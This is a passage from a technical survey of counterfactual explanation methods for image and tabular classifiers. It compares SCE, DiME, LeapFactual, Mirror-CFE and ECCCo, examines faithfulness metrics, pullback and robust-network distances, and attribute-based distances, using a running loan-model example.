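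*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) replaces the straight line between an input and its counterfactual with a path that avoids rare kinds of input, using a flow to estimate how common each kind is. Such a path may help an applicant who has to go through the intermediate stages. But a classifier gives the same output for an input however the applicant reached it, so the path has no bearing on a diagnosis.

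### Planted shortcuts in realistic images

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether realism is enough to reveal what an image classifier relies on. They planted or exploited shortcuts in three collections of images:

- **Tagged faces.** They added a mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of celebrity photographs so that it was correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier to detect smiles.
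- **Square.** Each artificial image shows a small square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background usually matches it. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learned to rely on it.
- **Tissue slides.** All the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital.

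The paper that introduced SCE compared it with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep images realistic. SCE first trains a smoother model to match the outputs of the classifier being explained, then follows that model's gradient instead of the classifier's. It stops only when the original classifier changes its output. After every step, it also restores pixels that didn't need to change, and it blocks each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones.

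Two of their measures bear directly on faithfulness. For the non-adversarial rate, they trained another copy of the classifier from a different random start and counted how many of the successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's output:

$$\text{non-adversarial rate} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that change both outputs}}{\text{counterfactuals that change the original's output}}$$

The correction gain measures how well the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers looks at each counterfactual. If only the shortcut has changed, say because the tag has vanished from a face that is still smiling, the counterfactual is added to the training set with the original label. The gain is the share of errors on images without the planted correlation that disappear after retraining. A negative gain means that retraining increased the errors.

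These are the results for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

| Images | Method | Changed the output | Also changed the copy's output | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
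| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Tissue slides | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME changed the output for most of the tagged faces, but only about one in eight of those changes also worked on the copy. The figure was 91% for an otherwise similar smile classifier without the tag. So a method can look reliable on one classifier and mostly exploit local quirks of another, even though a diffusion model filters its images in both cases. SCE had a perfect score on the tagged faces, but it fell to 63.9% when the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, another type of network.

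On Square, they also checked whether the counterfactuals mainly changed the background or the small square. The classifier relied mostly on the background. SCE changed the background about as often as that reliance would predict, FastDiME did so at 7% of that rate, and DiME never did. DiME's successful counterfactuals therefore did not reveal the feature the classifier relied on most, even though the diffusion model kept them realistic.

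Showing more than one counterfactual also helped. For a blond-hair classifier, SCE produced one image with darker hair and another with altered male or female features. The second suggests that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut, which someone who saw only the first would probably miss.

The researchers then removed the parts of SCE one at a time, on Square only. Without the diffusion model, SCE's non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and its gain from 93.4% to 32.8%, so realism improved both measures. Without smoothing, the search changed the output for only 2% of images and the gain was zero. Removing the rule against repeated changes lowered the gain only to 89.9%, and removing the step that restores pixels lowered it to 68.7%.

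### What agreement with a copy leaves out

The non-adversarial rate measures agreement between two models, but a counterfactual explains only one of them. A low rate therefore doesn't establish that few explanations are faithful, although the 2025 study interprets it that way. Suppose a copy of the loan model learns from ordinary applicants and misses the hidden bonus for savings that end in 7. The counterfactual that reveals the bonus would then count as adversarial, even though it describes the loan model correctly. A low non-adversarial rate is good evidence that a counterfactual will mislead people who generalise from it to other models, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes the model it explains.

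The measure may also favour SCE, because SCE searches with one copy that imitates the original classifier and the test uses another. Features that carry over to such copies help with both the search and the test, whether or not the original relies on them most. The correction gain is a useful check because it is based on accuracy on real labels, and SCE also leads on that measure.

The gains in the table are less certain than they look. Bender and colleagues ran a similar benchmark in 2026, with a revised procedure and four runs per method on Square. DiME's average gain was 69.1% instead of 9.3%. ACE averaged 38.8%, with a standard deviation about as large as that average. SCE still came first with 90.6%, but by a much smaller margin.

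The 2026 benchmark also included a blond-hair classifier with a planted link to gender. On this classifier, 96.5% of SCE's successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's output, although many of them added masks and textures to the faces. SCE's gain was 23.4%, compared with 35.5% for a newer method that changes one attribute at a time. Bender and colleagues now put the gain first when they compare methods. The gain is also biased, since it favors counterfactuals that expose the planted shortcut. A counterfactual that exposed some other quirk in the classifier might score zero.

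*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a search for realistic inputs that receive the new output from many models at once. This is sensible for an applicant whose bank may retrain its model before they reapply. It is a drawback for diagnosis, because the search filters out whatever is specific to the bank's current model.

### Past the model's own boundary

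Latent searches usually stop soon after the explained model changes its output. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LeapFactual* that the model's decision boundary may differ from the true one. An image that the model only just classifies as a 6 may lack the features of a real 6, and they consider such a counterfactual uninformative and possibly misleading.

The method of Cao and colleagues works in the latent space of an existing generator. They train an additional network to map random noise to the codes of images in a given class, using the classes that the explained model assigns. To turn an 8 into a 6, the method runs this network backwards for the class "8", which removes what makes the image an 8 but keeps the handwriting style, and then forwards for the class "6". It does this in small, partial steps until the explained model classifies the image as a 6. An optional second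 stage makes the forward steps slightly stronger than the backward ones, which pushes the image further into the new class. They call the results of this stage "reliable" counterfactuals.

On handwritten digits, an ordinary latent search reached the target class 82.8% of the time, while LeapFactual reached it 98.7% of the time, or 99.1% with the second stage. Cao and colleagues attribute the ordinary search's failures to gradients that vanish before it reaches the target. LeapFactual needs no gradient from the classifier, so it can in principle explain even the decisions of human annotators.

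A second experiment used photographs of galaxies in ten classes. A classifier trained on a fifth of the images was 81.1% accurate. Cao and colleagues made counterfactuals for it, labelled each with its target class, and trained again with these added to the training data. Accuracy fell to 79.7% with all the ordinary counterfactuals and rose to 82.4% with all the reliable ones.

They take this as evidence for the reliable counterfactuals, but it supports those only for improving a classifier. For diagnosing one, it favors the ordinary counterfactuals. These would make good training examples only if the weak classifier's boundary were roughly right. The ordinary ones probably did harm because many showed galaxies that this classifier put in the wrong class, and a person diagnosing it needs to see those errors. The second stage moves the images away from them.

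LeapFactual is also less sensitive to the explained model than it seems, because it uses only the model's labels. Suppose one classifier relies on the mouth and another on the copyright tag, but both give every training image the same label. The additional network would learn the same thing for both. Their counterfactuals could differ only if the classifiers labeled some image along the way differently. As with the loan model on the line, the data would set the direction and the classifier would mostly determine when to stop.

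*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. The method compares two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, separates what the sets share from what distinguishes them, and swaps only the distinguishing part. He and Gori present this as an advantage over using a classifier, because classifiers have biases and rely on shortcuts. The resulting images may teach a doctor about a disease, but they would be the same for every classifier of that disease, so they cannot explain any particular classifier's decision.

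### The case for realism

People use models on realistic inputs, which is still a good reason to want realistic counterfactuals. Dombrowski and colleagues require realism because they want to know how a network behaves on the data. Someone who wants to know why a hospital's model misclassifies patients' scans can reasonably leave out images that no scanner would produce.

The lender that rewards unusual savings is the hard case for this argument. If every applicant were on the line, the lender would never approve anyone, and it would be odd to say that its decisions depend on extra savings. But the rule matters if even one applicant has an inheritance. A generator trained on few such people may wrongly rule them out, so the argument holds only to the extent that the generator correctly represents which inputs the model will receive.

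Running both a raw-feature search and a latent search can reveal something that neither would alone. For the third lender, the raw-feature search finds that a little more savings would change the decision, while the latent search finds nothing. Together, these results suggest that the model responds to departures from the usual pattern. When both searches succeed but change different features, resetting those features one at a time shows which changes were needed to alter the decision.

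Another response is to still aim for typical inputs but drop the separate generator. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an external encoder can introduce biases unrelated to the classifier. ECCCo, the algorithm of Altmeyer and colleagues, uses the explained model itself to determine what is typical.

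## Distance in the model's own representation

ECCCo uses the explained model to judge whether an input is typical, but the same model can also supply the distance. A neural network turns each input into several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. If two inputs give nearly the same activations, the network treats them as nearly the same input, however different they look to a person. Writing *h*(*x*) for the activations at some layer, the distance between two inputs is

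$$d_h(x, x') = \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

Measuring distance in the model's own representation is appealing for diagnosis because it requires no generator trained on other data, and features the model ignores add nothing to the distance.

### The pullback metric

To find out which changes to an input count as small, we have to convert the distance between activations into a distance between inputs. This takes three steps.

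1. Change the input by a small amount δ. The activations then change by approximately *J*δ. Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each activation and a column for each input feature, whose entries are the rates at which the activations respond to the features.
2. The squared length of that change is (*J*δ)ᵀ(*J*δ).
3. Multiplying out gives

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

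The matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is called the pullback metric. If it were the identity matrix, the formula would give the ordinary L2 distance. Because *J* can vary between inputs, the length of a large change is the sum of the lengths of many small steps along a path. The shortest path between two inputs is called a geodesic.

The loan model's only internal quantity is its score, so *J* = (1, 2). For a change of *a* in income and *b* in savings,

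$$J^{\top} J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta = (a + 2b)^2$$

Every input that scores 4 has *a* + 2*b* = 1, so all of them are one unit from the applicant. An extra £10,000 of income, an extra £5,000 of savings, and an extra £30,000 of income with no savings left are all equally near. If the applicant gained £20,000 of income and lost £10,000 of savings, the distance would be zero, because the score would still be 3.

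Unlike the raw distances, this distance doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender switches to recording savings in thousands of pounds, the Jacobian changes to match and every distance stays the same. But we can't use this distance to choose among the candidates. We also can't use it to exclude changes that have no effect on the model, such as a different shoe size, because they add nothing to the distance.

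Larger networks have the same problem. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, proved that a metric carried back from a network's output is generally degenerate, meaning that some changes to the input have zero length. They group inputs connected by such changes into equivalence classes. According to *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), all the inputs in an equivalence class give the same output, and the metric of a classifier with *n* output probabilities has rank *n* − 1, because the probabilities must add up to 1. With two classes, the rank is 1. A colour photograph may have 150,000 numbers, so changes in the other 149,999 independent directions would have zero length.

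### Choosing a layer

Measuring at an earlier layer breaks many of the ties. Suppose one version of the loan model stores income and savings as two activations, then adds the income to twice the savings. The nearest approved input under *d*<sub>h</sub> has £2,000 more income and £4,000 more savings, as with L2. A second version stores income and doubled savings, then adds them. Its nearest approved input has £5,000 more income and £2,500 more savings.

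The two versions give every applicant the same score. Someone who wants an explanation of the internal computation might welcome the difference between them, but here it reflects only where the model does the doubling. In many networks, an engineer could double a neuron's activation and halve the weights applied to it without changing any output. So units are again a problem when distance is measured inside the model, though they weren't at the output. Training sets these units, so at least nobody picks them for a particular explanation.

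The alternative is to accept the ties and add another criterion. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) studies searches in the representation space of a pretrained encoder. It pairs the estimated distance from an input's representation to the decision boundary with the distance to its *k*th nearest neighbour in the target class. When the second distance is large, real examples of that class are far away. The study tests whether the two distances together predict how often a search succeeds, how far it goes and how much work it takes.

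For the loan model, the added criterion would entirely determine the explanation. If it gives priority to small L2 changes, the applicant is told of changes of £2,000 in income and £4,000 in savings. If it gives priority to applicants on the line where savings follow income, the changes are £5,000 and £2,500. So for any method that claims to use the model's own representation, the other criteria used to choose the counterfactual also matter.

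### The classifier's metric inside a generator

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, combine a classifier's activations with a generator. They use the classifier's last hidden layer, where the decision boundary is flat, and a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder that treats codes and decoded values as uncertain. Leaving out the terms for that uncertainty, their metric on the latent code *z* is

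$$M(z) = J_g^{\top}\, J_h^{\top} J_h\, J_g$$

*J*<sub>g</sub> turns a small latent step into a change in the input, and *J*<sub>h</sub> turns that into a change in the classifier's activations. At each step the search multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of *M*, so it favours steps that move the output towards the target while changing the activations little. The omitted terms make steps count as longer where the decoder is uncertain, which is mostly far from the training data.

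On census records, Pegios and colleagues compared plain latent steps, steps corrected for the decoder alone, and steps corrected for both decoder and classifier. After 100 steps, the average distance from a counterfactual to the nearest training record was 0.33 with plain steps, 0.06 with the decoder correction and 0.07 with both corrections. The gap is partly due to the plain search going further into the target class, where it reached an average confidence of 94%, compared with 85% and 83% for the corrected searches. But the corrected searches still stayed closer to the data at equal confidence.

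The decoder's correction therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect. On a set of credit records, adding the classifier's metric moved counterfactuals further from the original input at the same confidence. Pegios and colleagues suggest that these counterfactuals may be more realistic and actionable, but their scores measure closeness, realism and success, not what the classifier relies on.

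The loan model on the line shows why the classifier's metric may add so little. The generator has one latent coordinate, income, and each unit of it adds half a unit of savings, so *J*<sub>h</sub>*J*<sub>g</sub> = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 and *M* = 4. *M* changes the size of each step, but it cannot restore a direction that the generator has left out, so the search can still move in only one direction. It still ends at (1.5, 1.25), as does the search for the lender that ignores savings.

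### Distance from a robust network

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, object to using the classifier's activations at all, arguing that a brittle classifier yields a brittle metric. An ordinary image classifier responds to patterns that people cannot see, so distances between its activations don't match what people regard as similar. A powerful generator can then produce realistic images that are close by this measure but merely fool the classifier.

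They take the metric from another network instead, one that has had adversarial training on a large collection of photographs. The network contributes activations from several layers, and each layer's weight is one divided by its number of activations, so that large layers do not dominate. The search has two phases:

1. Pick any real image of the target class and connect it to the original by a path through the generator's latent space. Adjust the points along the path until the sum of squared changes in the robust network's activations is as small as possible.
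2. Release the far end of the path. Keep minimising the same sum, with a growing penalty if the explained classifier no longer assigns the end to the target class. At intervals, cut the path back to the nearest point that the classifier already puts in that class.

On photographs of animals, they compared this method with the classifier-guided method of Pegios and colleagues, which they had adapted to images. The two methods changed the output 95% and 94% of the time. They then used another robust network to score whether each counterfactual lay among real images of the target class, with a positive score meaning that it did. The new method averaged 0.74 and the older one 0.05.

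A different measure is more relevant to faithfulness because it uses the explained classifier. It divides the rise in the target class's score by the size of the change in the classifier's last hidden activations. Because the score is a weighted sum of those activations, the ratio is proportional to the cosine between the change and the weights. The measure therefore applies Bender and colleagues' alignment condition inside the network. The new method scored 0.43 and the classifier-guided one 0.25. This is good evidence that a borrowed metric need not lead to indirect changes in the explained classifier's activations. However, the same change in activations could come from a new pair of ears or from a faint pattern in the fur, and only the ears would be plainly visible in the image.

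The explained classifier has little influence on which counterfactual the method shows. Zaher and colleagues state that the robust network is never the same model as the classifier, which only determines whether the end of the path has the right class. They found that plain latent search gave much more sensible images when the explained classifier was robust. Their method gave even more sensible images for an ordinary classifier than plain latent search gave for a robust one, and they describe the method's behaviour as "driven primarily by the induced robust geometry". But explanations of brittle and robust classifiers should look different. When they applied the method to two classifiers with different architectures, it changed ears, muzzles and fur for both. Perhaps both classifiers rely on those features, but the images would probably look much the same if they did not.

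It is also unclear how much the metric contributes to the result. Zaher and colleagues write that it assigns large distances to adversarial changes, but by their formula a change gets a large distance only if the robust network's activations respond to it. Adversarial training teaches a network not to respond to faint patterns, so the metric should assign small distances to changes that add them. The metric clearly affects the paths, which looked smoother than those under an ordinary network's metric when both ends were fixed. But the rival methods searched from the original image, while theirs searched backwards from a real image of the target class. That difference could explain part of the result.

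Despite the objection to brittle metrics, their brittleness can be useful for diagnosis. If the classifier being explained is brittle, its distances should be brittle too. A metric that hides this may produce a better picture of a dog, but the explanation then omits a real property of the classifier.

### Crossing the boundary in feature space

The Mirror-CFE method, which *Looking in the mirror* introduced in September 2025, keeps the classifier's own last hidden layer and works out the counterfactual there before making any image. Between two classes the boundary at this layer is flat, so it can act as a mirror. If *w* is the difference between the two classes' weights and *b* the difference between their constants, the method moves the original activations *z* to

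$$z_k = z - 2k\, \frac{w^{\top} z + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

At *k* = 0.5 the point is on the boundary, and at *k* = 1 it is the mirror image of the original, with the probabilities of the two classes swapped. If the loan model's activations were income and savings, the applicant would reach (1.2, 1.4) at the boundary and (1.4, 1.8) at the mirror image. The mirror image scores 5, which is as far above the threshold as the applicant was below it.

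This method depends on the explained model more than the others described so far, since the classifier's weights determine both the direction and the length of the change. But people can't view a list of activations as an image, and the activations have no readable labels, although researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for nameable directions among them. Mirror-CFE therefore trains a decoder to turn *z*<sub>k</sub> into an image that looks real and produces the intended activations when the classifier processes it.

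When the decoder's designers also trained it to keep images close to the original in pixels, it began adding invisible noise that changed the class. They replaced that rule with one based on ratios of distances. If the counterfactual's activations are twice as far from those of some target image as from the original's, its pixels should also be roughly twice as far from the target's as from the original's.

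The first image to change class was often still hard to interpret. For handwritten digits, the edits to the strokes were small and sensible. For clothing, the designers judged most of the first images adversarial, except for T-shirts that became pullovers by gaining sleeves. They judged the first image for a blood cell adversarial too. The changes became visible as *k* approached 1. So even in the classifier's own representation, the nearest counterfactual can look adversarial. But about 99% of the first images for clothing and blood cells kept their new class after blurring, which suggests that most of them did not depend on very fine noise.

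The designers also checked whether the classifier responds to the generated images as calculated. Its confidence in the target class differed from the planned value by an average of 0.014 on digits, 0.024 on clothing and 0.015 on blood cells. Few methods can be checked this way, because few specify in advance which activations the counterfactual should have. However, the check cannot detect whether the decoder changed something that the classifier ignores, because the activations would still match.

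The gradual transition can help find errors. In the clothing data, the classifier labelled a checked coat as a shirt. As the method changed the image towards the label "coat", it removed the checks. Many shirts in the data are checked, so the pattern may have caused the mistake. This could be tested by removing only the checks.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, train the classifier and the generator together in one latent space, so no decoder has to be attached afterwards. The classifier compares an input's code with a prototype for each class. Because its boundary is flat by construction, a simple formula gives the counterfactual for any confidence the user requests. The method cannot explain a classifier already in use, but it shows what it would take to generate images and make decisions from the same representation.

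### Typical inputs from the model itself

Altmeyer and colleagues use the explained model differently, to pull the counterfactual towards inputs that the model considers typical of the target class. With their optional mapping to a latent space left out, ECCCo minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x') + \lambda_1\, \text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first term penalises outputs other than the target class *y*⁺, and the cost is an ordinary distance from the original input. The energy 𝓔 is the negative of the raw score for the target class, so it is low for inputs that are typical according to the model. The last term penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which compares the input with held-out data and lists every class that it cannot reasonably rule out. Longer lists receive a larger penalty.

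In the loan model the energy is simply minus the score. If the cost is squared L2 distance, the cost and energy terms alone are lowest at

$$(a, b) = \frac{\lambda_2}{2\lambda_1}\,(1, 2)$$

With equal weights, the counterfactual gives the applicant £5,000 more income and £10,000 more savings, for a score of 5.5. The energy term has pushed it well past the boundary, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots. But the ratio of added income to added savings still depends on the L2 distance term, so it would change if savings were recorded in thousands, as it did in the raw-feature search.

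To score the results, they draw a set of samples *S* from what the model has learned about the target class and compute

$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{dist}(x', s)$$

Implausibility is the same average over real examples of the target class. The table gives both measures for the California Housing dataset. The plain ensemble averages several ordinary networks. The other consists of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic data as well as classify it.

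| Explained model | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the plain ensemble, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by about 9% but raised implausibility by more than 70%, as the definitions predict for a model that has learned the data badly. For the joint energy models, faithfulness and plausibility no longer conflicted, and REVISE did as well as ECCCo even though it searches the latent space of a separate generator. Using a separate generator therefore does the least harm when the model being explained has learned much the same thing as the generator.

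On MNIST the differences are tiny. For a simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243, the search of Wachter and colleagues 0.247 and REVISE 0.248. For a better image network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248 and the search of Wachter and colleagues 0.249. Some of these gaps are statistically clear because the scores varied so little between runs, but differences in the third decimal place seem unlikely to matter to a reader.

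ECCCo+, a variant that searches only the directions in which the data vary most, made the digits more plausible but raised unfaithfulness for the simple network from 0.243 to 0.246. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable networks may be especially sensitive to the variation that those directions miss. If so, this is a milder version of the problem with the lender that rewards unusual savings, whose rule depended on a direction the generator had left out.

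### A distance inside the test

The unfaithfulness score needs its own distance measure, which Altmeyer and colleagues chose case by case. They used Euclidean distance for tabular data and structural dissimilarity for images. Structural dissimilarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

The choice of units can change which explanation counts as more faithful. The loan model's typical approved applicants average about £90,000 in income and £95,000 in savings, and for simplicity we assume every sample has these values. Suppose one explanation points to an applicant with £40,000 in income and £10,000 in savings, and another points to an applicant with £10,000 in income and £20,000 in savings. With both features in units of £10,000, their distances from the samples are 9.9 and 11.0, so the first explanation, which is about income, is more faithful. If savings are recorded in thousands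 instead, with the same model and samples, the distances become 85.1 and 75.4, and the second explanation, which is about savings, is more faithful.

Measuring the score in the model's activations would remove the dependence on input units, but it would require choosing a layer, and the score would then favour methods that search with that layer. A low score also has no fixed meaning, because even a perfect sample from the model's own distribution would be some distance from the other samples. A test with a planted feature avoids many of these problems.

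### Changing the model instead

If faithful counterfactuals look strange because the model has learned something strange, another option is to train a different model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and three colleagues generate counterfactuals throughout training and feed them back to the network. Apart from the usual classification loss and a term that keeps the energies from growing too large, the training objective has two parts. One is the difference in energy

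$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+)$$

where *x*⁺ is a real example of the target class and *x*′ a finished counterfactual. Reducing it teaches the network that real examples are typical and that its current counterfactuals are not. The other part takes unfinished counterfactuals, which have barely moved from the original, and teaches the network to keep giving them the original label. This works as adversarial training.

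Across nine datasets, the average distance from counterfactuals to real examples fell by about 16%. It fell by 59% on an artificial set of concentric circles, about 10% on three of the four tables of real data and 6% on MNIST, but barely changed on the fourth table, of census records. Here too, the choice of measure affects whether the method seems to have worked. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals and the real examples as whole sets, fell by 34% on the census data but showed no reliable change on MNIST.

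Searches for counterfactuals failed more often after the training, because it had removed many of the small, strange changes that could flip a prediction. The share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on a set of credit-card records. But the networks became much more resistant to attack, with little loss of ordinary accuracy on most datasets.

Training worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. With those from REVISE, improvements were usually smaller, and implausibility sometimes increased. The proposed explanation is that a network learns little about its own errors from images whose realism comes from another model. This result is useful indirect evidence about faithfulness, but the comparison favours ECCCo because its search uses the same energy as the training objective.

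The method can also make a network rely less on a chosen feature, such as age. On the credit-card data, the measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. Because the model itself changes, an explanation that leaves out age can be accurate. Baron's dishonest bank, by contrast, kept race out of its explanations by adjusting the distance, while its model went on using race. Accuracy still isn't guaranteed, because a network may infer age from other features, and on another credit dataset the sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

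A lender that has not yet deployed a model could reasonably prefer one trained this way. But as with adversarial training, the new model's counterfactuals do not explain a model already in use.

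## Distance in named attributes

An attribute distance counts how many nameable properties, such as "smiling" or "wears glasses", differ between the original input and the counterfactual, or adds up the sizes of those differences. These properties already have names, so a person doesn't have to find words for the change, as they would for a change in the network's activations.

A loan application already lists its attributes by name, but a photograph's attributes have to be identified from its pixels. A search produces thousands of new photographs, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually train a second network, called an oracle, on labelled photographs and count the attributes for which its answer differs between the original and the counterfactual. They can also use a dictionary, a list of directions in a network's activations, ideally with one direction per attribute.

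### Counting attributes

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) gives a formula for the oracle version. For one image *x* and its counterfactual *x*′, it comes to

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,\mathbb{1}\big(O_a(x') > \beta\big) \neq \mathbb{1}\big(O_a(x) > \beta\big)\Big]$$

Here *A* is the set of attributes and *O*<sub>a</sub> is the oracle's output for attribute *a*, which counts as present when this output is above β. 𝟙 equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Most studies report the average over many images from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

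A counterfactual that changes one attribute is easy to state in a sentence, such as "The model would not have answered 'blond' if the hair had been dark." Unlike a list of altered pixels, it also suggests a generalisation in terms people already use. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* also favours few changes because a user is more likely to be able to act on them, but this makes the explanation more useful as advice rather than more faithful to the model.

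On the loan model the count behaves like L0. Income alone and savings alone each count as one change, so it can't show that the model gives savings twice the weight. Taking size into account does not necessarily help. Bender and colleagues score how far a change is concentrated in one attribute:

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\Delta\|_1 / \|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where Δ lists the changes in *n* attributes. Income alone and savings alone both score a perfect 1. Adding £2,000 of income and £4,000 of savings, which reflects the model's weights exactly, scores 0.18.

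### A low count can hide a shortcut

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) objects to the count for a different reason. Many CelebA attributes tend to occur together with smiling, and a smile classifier may have learned to use several of them as shortcuts. If one search method reveals all of these shortcuts and another edits only the mouth, the second looks better because its count is lower, even though it hides the shortcuts.

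They proposed a replacement called correlation difference:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa} \right|$$

For a target attribute *q* such as smiling, *c*<sub>qa</sub> is its correlation with attribute *a* in the human labels, and the second term is the correlation between the changes in *q* and *a* across the counterfactuals. On the smile classifier, the proposed method, DiME, changed fewer attributes on average than DiVE (3.72 versus 4.63), but their correlation differences were nearly the same (2.30 and 2.36).

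Correlation difference corrects one bias but adds another, because it judges counterfactuals against correlations in the data. Counterfactuals for a classifier that uses only the mouth should change only the mouth, but correlation difference would penalize them for not changing the other attributes that correlate with smiling in CelebA.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) runs one classifier's counterfactuals through classifiers for other attributes and reports how much each output changes with the first classifier's, from −1 for opposite changes to 1 for matching ones. It applies no standard to these values, which describe what the counterfactuals changed but don't show whether the explained classifier needed every change. Determining that requires a further test on the explained classifier. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025),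 the counterfactuals that aged young faces for an age-estimation model often added glasses. The researchers then compared the model's estimates for original and edited faces and found a spurious correlation.

### Features outside the vocabulary

Doctors check a mole for the "ABCDE" of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter, and evolution over time. An explanation limited to these five attributes could not mention surgical markings on the skin, which real melanoma classifiers have relied on. The search for an explanation might find nothing, or report an attribute that happens to accompany the markings. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) acknowledges that its own method, which picks explanations from a prepared bank of concepts, shares this limit with many other concept-based methods.

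One remedy is to derive the attributes from the classifier. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a generator with several controls, each of which had to change the output of the classifier being explained. A second network predicted which control had been adjusted from the images before and after. Training penalised the generator when the prediction was wrong, so that the controls would produce visibly different changes.

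Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on a smile classifier whose training photographs showed smiles only on people with blond hair or a fringe. One knob turned hair blond and the other added a fringe. When they gave an older method two knobs but no network to guess which one had moved, both knobs made the same change. A separately trained network correctly identified which knob had moved 95.0% of the time with DISSECT and 18.7% of the time with the older method. On artificial pictures of moles, DISSECT also found the surgical markings. But someone still has to look at each change and name it, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that DISSECT is not guaranteed to find every bias or to produce only knobs that people can interpret.

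A fixed vocabulary can at least be tested for gaps. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of named concepts whose erasure from a classifier's activations changes its output. They keep only images for which the full vocabulary works as an explanation. If erasing every concept on the list leaves the output unchanged, the classifier must be using something not on the list. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the vocabulary is complete, since it can contain enough to change the output and still lack the feature that matters most.

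The same experiments show that many different sets of concepts can be minimal for a single image. Canizales and colleagues call a set minimal if no concept can be dropped from it. Using a vocabulary of 300 concepts and car photographs that a standard network had classified correctly, they found an average of 1,602 minimal sets per image with one method of erasing concepts and 56 with another. Some sets are also hard to interpret, even though they use ordinary words. For example, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the output for some photographs of ships.

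### Attributes that change together

In CelebA, blond hair correlates with being female, wearing heavy make-up and being labelled attractive. A generator trained on these faces may change all four attributes together even if the classifier responds only to the hair. The number of changed attributes would be the same if the classifier responded to all four.

An oracle can make the confusion worse if it has learned the same correlations as the classifier. The smile classifier relied on a copyright-like tag in the corner. If the oracle had been trained on the same tagged photographs, removing the tag would change both outputs. The count would include one changed attribute, "smiling", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises smiles.

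Jeanneret and colleagues doubt the usual oracles for this reason. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* nevertheless used the 40 outputs of a network trained on CelebA as a stand-in for each face's true attributes. For tissue slides, however, it trained the oracle on the full collection, where diagnosis did not depend on the hospital. In their 2026 benchmark, Bender and colleagues balanced the oracle's training photographs by hair colour and sex until the oracle was over 90% accurate for every combination. This addresses the correlation between hair colour and sex but leaves others, such as the one between sex and make-up.

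### Editing one direction

Bender and colleagues (2026) try to prevent entanglement with the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), which changes one dictionary entry at a time.

1. A frozen encoder, meaning a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, turns the image into a list of numbers *z*. For faces they used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
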